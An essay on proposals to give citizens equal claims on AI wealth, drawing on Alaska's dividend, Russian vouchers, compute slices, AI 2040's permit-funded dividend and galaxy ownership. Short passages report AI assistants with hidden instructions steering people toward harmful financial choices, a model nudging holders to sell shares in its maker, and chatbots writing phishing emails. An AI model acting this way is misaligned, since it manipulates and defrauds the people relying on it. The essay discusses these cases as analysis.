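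Alaska's record suggests that r can be small. The state has not paid the full formula amount in any year since the veto, although the 2022 dividend came much closer than the others. If the chance of a full restoration had been 20 percent a year, there would have been about a one-in-nine chance of going ten years without one. When the legislature cuts the dividend, hundreds of thousands of people lose money, which should make them a powerful group, but many of them also want the schools and roads that the money now pays for. Restoring the full dividend later does not repay what they lost in earlier years.

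Citizens also have a weaker legal claim to a dividend than to shares of their own. A government that confiscated personal shares would normally owe compensation. Alaska's courts have called the dividend "merely an economic interest" that deserves only minimal protection under the state's guarantee of equal treatment. When the legislature pays less than the formula provides, it owes nobody the difference.

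A dividend can be restored only while the fund still has its assets. Alaska can return to its old formula because its constitution protected the principal during the lean years, but Nauru could not vote to recover buildings that creditors had taken. Sanders's fund would have no constitutional protection. A later Congress could cut the payments and restore them after the next election, but if it had also sold the shares, the public would have to buy them back at their new price.

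## What changes when the asset is AI capital or compute

Most Russians who sold their vouchers had never seen a company's accounts. A citizen who owned AI shares could ask an AI to read the accounts, compare offers and explain the terms. But AI would also help buyers and swindlers. And if it replaced people's jobs, they could lose the wages without which they might have to sell their shares, as well as the ability to defend their interests by striking.

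### An adviser for every holder

Good advice prevents only sales that are mistakes. Many Russians who sold a voucher for $10 needed money or expected managers to keep the profits, and even a perfect adviser might have told them to sell. People who exchanged vouchers for shares would have gained more from advice, since they had little idea which companies were worth owning. Buyers of MMM shares would also have gained more, because an adviser could have shown them with simple arithmetic that the pyramid had to collapse.

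*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025), an early test of AI investment advice, compared portfolios recommended by language models with a broad index fund. The recommended portfolios were riskier on all five measures, which included concentration in one country or industry, a tilt toward recently popular investments, and high fees. Attempts to correct these biases only partly worked. Newer models are much more capable and may do better. But when people leave a common fund for their own portfolios, some will again do better than others by luck, whoever advises them.

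The company that makes the AI adviser may also have its own interest in what the holder decides. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. In the financial decisions, about six in ten people moved toward a harmful option when the assistant had hidden instructions to steer them, compared with a little over a third of those with a neutral assistant. People may be more careful with their own savings than in an experiment. Still, an AI company would have a conflict of interest if its model advised people on whether to sell their shares in that company. If 200 million holders used the model and it persuaded an extra 1 percent to sell, two million more people would sell, and no single customer could notice.

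Fraud was already a large problem before most swindlers used AI. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to it in 2024, including $5.7 billion to investment scams, according to the Federal Trade Commission. We can't tell from these totals how much AI contributed. In a 2025 test, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding used chatbots to write phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11 percent clicked. That doesn't mean they would have lost money, and a human con artist might have done as well, but AI could increase fraud without being more convincing than a person if it is far cheaper.

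A scam that takes L from each victim and costs k per person contacted pays whenever the fraction of people who fall for it exceeds

k / L

If a scammer spends $50 worth of time on each call and each victim loses a claim worth $5,000, the scam must fool more than one person in 100 to profit. If an AI makes each call for five cents, that threshold falls to one in 100,000. Equal claims make the scam even easier, because every adult owns the same thing and the scammer can use the same script on everyone.

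AI that screens calls and messages could stop much of this, though the people most at risk may be the least likely to use it. A central register of owners, like the lists that Alaska Native corporations keep, would protect them without relying on their judgment, especially if transfers took effect only after a waiting period.

Honest buyers would also get better at bargaining. A buyer whose AI can estimate each holder's debts could offer each one slightly more than the least they would accept, and keep nearly all the gain from the trade. Where several buyers compete, an adviser that collects their offers is a good defense.

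### When people have to sell

Without wages, a person with only a small claim would have to sell it. Suppose someone needs N dollars a year and owns a holding worth W that earns a return r. If r × W is less than N, they have to sell part of the holding every year, and it runs out after

(1/r) × ln(N / (N − rW))

years. The table assumes that a person needs $20,000 a year and earns 5 percent.

| Holding per person | Yearly income | How long the holding lasts |
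|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | 6 months |
| $20,600 | $1,030 | 13 months |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | 14 years |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | Indefinitely |

The second row shows what each American would get if Congress split Sanders's entire $7 trillion fund into personal shares. Ownership would become unequal even if nobody cheated these owners or gave them bad advice, because people with no other savings would sell everything in little more than a year, while those with large portfolios could keep their new shares. A sale ban would keep the shares equal, but it would leave the poorest with $1,030 a year to live on. People with small claims would therefore also need a basic income or some other support.

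If the claim instead pays $45,000 a year, everyone can cover $20,000 of needs and save $25,000, so nobody has to sell. (At a 30 percent return, a holding of about $67,000 would be enough to cover those needs.) But a larger payment also makes the claim more valuable. The right to $45,000 a year forever is worth $90,000 to someone who discounts the future at 50 percent a year and $450,000 to someone who discounts it at 10 percent. Impatient people could therefore still sell for a fifth of what the buyer thinks the right is worth. Governments may find a sale ban easier to defend at this level of payment, since nobody would need to sell to buy food.

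### Slices of compute

Shares can sit untouched in an account for decades, but computing time is lost if nobody uses it. The slice of compute that Altman proposed would therefore be more like a stream of perishable goods than a piece of property.

Suppose each person gets a slice of 500 hours a year on an advanced chip. If an hour rents for $2, the slice is worth $1,000 a year. Someone who uses 200 hours and forgets about the rest loses $600, because unused hours can't be saved for the next year. In the 1994 Russian poll, 12 percent of people had done nothing with their vouchers, so a sensible scheme would rent out unused hours automatically and send the holder the money. For most people, the slice would then work like a cash dividend that rises and falls with the price of compute.

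Slices may be worth more when pooled. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or the yearly slices of 14,400 people at 500 hours each, and it needs the chips in one place at the same time. If such blocks rent for $3 an hour while hours rented separately bring $2, pooling adds $500 to the value of each slice. Competing aggregators would pass most of this gain on to holders, and a cooperative could pass on all of it minus its costs, but a single dominant aggregator could keep it. Pooling compute would be as easy as pooling vouchers, since hours on chips of the same kind are interchangeable.

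Pooling does not require anyone to give up the right to future slices. Suppose a slice pays rent for 40 years, starting with $1,000 at the end of the first year and growing by 10 percent a year. The holder discounts the future at 50 percent a year and an aggregator at 10 percent.

| What the holder sells | Worth to the holder | Worth to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| The first year's slice | $667 | $909 |
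| The right to all 40 slices | $2,500 | $36,364 |

On the first year's slice, the two differ by only $242, so no price they agree on can be very bad for the holder. For the lifetime right, the aggregator might offer $4,000, which looks generous because it is four times the first year's rent. The aggregator would earn this back during the fourth year and collect the rent for another 36 years. In the last year, each slice would bring in about $41,000. If a million people accepted, the aggregator would pay $4 billion and receive about $440 billion over the 40 years.

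A rule against selling more than one year's slice at a time would prevent most of this loss while still letting people raise some cash. Alaskans who sold their dividends in the 1980s had this protection by accident, because they could apply only for the current year's payment. The rule would also have to cover loans and contracts that promise later slices, or buyers would use those instead.

Sellers would also need to know what a slice is. If it is a fixed number of hours on a particular chip, and the rent for that chip falls by 30 percent a year, the slice will earn about $3,300 in total, so someone who sold it for $4,000 made a good deal. A fixed fraction of all compute, by contrast, grows as the total grows. Altman spoke of a slice of GPT-7's compute, and a claim tied to a single model could lose most of its value when the next model arrives.

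The power an aggregator could gain depends on how much of all compute the public slices cover. If they cover a tenth and the aggregator buys a third of them, it controls about 3 percent of all compute. If they cover half, buying a third gives it control of about 17 percent.

### Shares without votes, and value that moves away

Citizens who own shares in AI companies might have very little say in them. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and according to Fortune its structure gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, enough to outvote citizens even if they owned every other share.

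The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The structure may benefit the public, since a board that shareholders cannot replace is freer to spend money on safety. It also removes one cause of reconcentration, because nobody could take over the company by buying citizens' shares. But people who control a company while owning little of it lose little if its profits are diverted, which caused much of the trouble in Russia. American courts and auditors would make outright diversion much harder.

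Sanders's bill tries to get around such arrangements by giving the public half of every class of stock. Trammell and Ho mention a milder option, letting minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy. A veto over deals between a company and its affiliates would be especially useful for AI. Suppose the public owns half of a developer that licenses its model to a sister company for $2 billion a year, when an outside customer would pay $8 billion. The public loses $3 billion a year, half of the shortfall, while the developer's accounts show only a modest licensing business. Russian oil managers used the same kind of deal, but it is harder to detect with a unique model because outsiders have no market price to check the license against, as they do for oil.

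The value can also move without any dishonest deal. An AI model is a file that a company can copy in hours, and much of a developer's other value lies in employees who can leave to start a new firm. If new firms outside the scheme take a tenth of today's companies' remaining business each year, claims on those companies will cover 35 percent of the industry after ten years. Sanders's bill would include new companies, but only after their yearly AI receipts pass $200 million. The donated 5 percent stakes under discussion in 2026 include no way to add new companies.

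A tax on the use of AI would be harder to escape. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes token taxes, which are surcharges on model use collected at the point of sale. (Language models process text in small pieces called tokens.) A country could then collect revenue from AI used within its borders, even if the model is hosted elsewhere, and new firms would pay as soon as they had customers. Irwin and colleagues think governments could enforce the tax through systems for monitoring compute. But a company that used its own models to design drugs or trade stocks would make no taxable sale, so the tax would need a separate rule for internal use.

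### Why would the owners keep paying?

Every claim depends on someone who will enforce it. Ordinary people have had some leverage over enforcement because workers can strike and governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies. If machines could replace every striker, owners would lose almost nothing in a general strike. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labor for their economies or armed forces.

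Trammell and Ho explain how transfers could survive without such bargaining power. A rich person who evades taxes today faces a legal system that other rich people's taxes help to fund. Those other rich people keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. Such an arrangement could support people who contribute nothing to production, as long as each owner expects the others to enforce it. But by the same logic, owners could sustain the payments by private agreement, and Trammell and Ho point out that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset such an agreement.

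Rich countries' support for the elderly shows that such arrangements can last, but pensions are not a close match for a basic income after AGI. Today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. The owner of a robot company would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income. On the other hand, pensioners are a minority of voters, while nearly every voter would receive a basic income after AGI.

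Kuwait and Qatar are closer to the AI case in one respect, because their governments pay citizens generously out of oil and gas revenue although foreigners do most of the work. People can evidently keep receiving income after their labor is no longer needed. But citizens of neither country can vote out the ruling family, and most foreign residents do not share in the benefits.

Economic growth makes the basic guarantee easier to keep. Paying every American $20,000 a year would now cost about $6.8 trillion, or more than a fifth of the country's output. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would take about 2 percent of it, and owners might pay that much just to avoid unrest. Growth doesn't make an equal share of the wealth easier to keep in this way, because giving up half of all capital income still means giving up half, however large the economy becomes. Loss of bargaining power therefore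 threatens equality much more than it threatens a minimum income.

Claims in the form of compute slices may give the public a little leverage, because holders could jointly refuse to let anyone use their slices. This would be a weak version of the kill switches that Trammell and Ho describe. If public slices covered a tenth of all compute, the threat would be about as serious as a strike by a tenth of the workforce. It would work only if the companies housing the machines obeyed the holders, and people who had sold their rights to an aggregator could not take part.

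Another approach is to give more people around the world a reason to protect shareholders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests developing AGI in companies with wide international shareholding, stronger corporate governance and a lower risk of expropriation. This would give foreigners a way to own part of the industry, which the American proposals do not offer. But people would have to buy the shares, so ownership would start out as unequal as savings.

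### Plan A's permits and dividend

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six researchers published on July 9, 2026, includes a detailed plan for an equal AI income that does not use shares. The researchers call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

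In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They and other countries later let robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies need a permit for each robot and chip, and governments auction the permits, according to *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, a blog post about the plan. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit costs around $200,000.

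The government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a dividend of $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a starting figure of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend is pegged to compute because most other prices are falling fast, so the two accounts may be adjusting for falling prices differently.

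The 2032 figures are at least consistent with one another. If the cap had risen from 20 million robots to 80 million, companies would need 60 million new permits, which would raise $12 trillion at $200,000 each. A dividend of $45,000 for about 270 million adults also costs about $12 trillion, and compute permits would raise additional money. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, calls the $200,000 price too low under the plan's own assumptions.

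Permits would avoid several of the problems that ruined earlier claims. A company would have to pay for them before using a robot, so it could not reduce the dividend by hiding profits or moving them to an affiliate. New firms would need permits too. Citizens could sell only their right to future payments, which the law could protect as it protects Social Security.

However, the dividend would depend on keeping robots scarce, because a permit is valuable only if companies want more robots than the cap allows. If the government raised the cap until companies had all the robots they wanted, the permit price would fall to zero and the dividend would disappear, even though the economy would be producing more than ever. Citizens who lived on permit fees would have a reason to vote for a tight cap, and companies to lobby against it. If the caps end once the world considers AI safe, the dividend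 will need another source.

Governments could also give the permits away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market, but to reward AI companies for efficiency instead of size. A cap can do that whoever gets the first permits, but the public receives money only if the government sells them. Even an auction can fail, as Russia's loans for shares did, if officials admit only a few favored bidders.

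The review expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Countries would disagree about what counts as a robot, and about whether to set limits by population or by the number of robots each country already has. The reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to employment, without regulation, is 2031, a year before the cap. Households that lost their wages that year would not yet have a dividend, and lenders would be eager to lend to them against future dividends.

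By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs, so almost everyone depends on government payments. Alexander writes that the plan relies on trustworthy AI advisers to help voters and politicians see which policies will work. These advisers would need to be independent of the companies that buy the permits. Alaska's experience suggests that informing voters may not be enough to protect the payments. Voters there understood the dividend formula well enough, but their legislature still set it aside when the state needed money for services.

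The plan is much less equal across borders. Benzinga reports that the United States would also pay about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The plan excludes China because China has its own AI boom. The payments would transform many people's lives, but the average payment in 2035 would be one percent of the American dividend.

### Who would own the galaxies?

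An equal dividend leaves existing fortunes in place, and in the plan's epilogue those fortunes determine who owns much of the universe. By one rough estimate, humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or two and a half for every person alive. In the epilogue's scenario, people receive claims on these resources and can trade them for assets on Earth. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, and everyone else becomes a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. Alexander says the AI Futures Project left this out of the main text because it worried that galaxy auctions would put policymakers off.

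The accompanying supplement on space considers making people wait before selling, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also raises the possibility of distributing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a thousand years. It warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for it.

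Critics answer that the epilogue repeats the mistake of Russia's vouchers, since the claims become concentrated only because people are allowed to sell them. They would forbid all sales, as well as loans and very long leases that amount to sales. The usual reply is that a ban prevents trades that would benefit both sides. The critics think these resources could affect how long people live, as well as how much luxury they enjoy. If resources provide computing power, and more computing power lets the minds that run on it live longer, a person with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as a person with one. On that view, selling a galaxy is closer to selling part of one's life than to selling a share. Anyone who doubts that people will live as software has less reason to accept the comparison.

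Distributing the resources in stages might achieve much the same result without a ban. Suppose the first tenth went to people in proportion to their current stock holdings, and every later tenth went to everyone equally. The richest 10 percent of people would own 93 percent of that first tenth but only about 18 percent of the whole. Later rounds would also let people correct mistakes made in earlier ones. However, if every person gets an equal share, people could gain by copying themselves, so the rule would need to count a person and their copies as one. The early owners would also have centuries to use their wealth to change the rules.

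A coauthor of *AI 2040* later commented on the Alignment Forum that its epilogue is meant as a concrete sketch, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AIs by then. Others doubt that today's property rights will survive. Ownership is an entry in a government's records, and an AI more powerful than any government would respect it only if its makers had successfully trained it to.

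To avoid relying on distant governments for enforcement, the supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for example after a universal vote. Such a guard could make a sale ban nearly impossible to evade, which no government on Earth has managed, but it could protect an unequal first distribution just as reliably. Forethought warns that rules that are too hard to change could lock in a bad policy, while rules that are too easy to change would let someone rewrite them for their own benefit. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only its narrow code.
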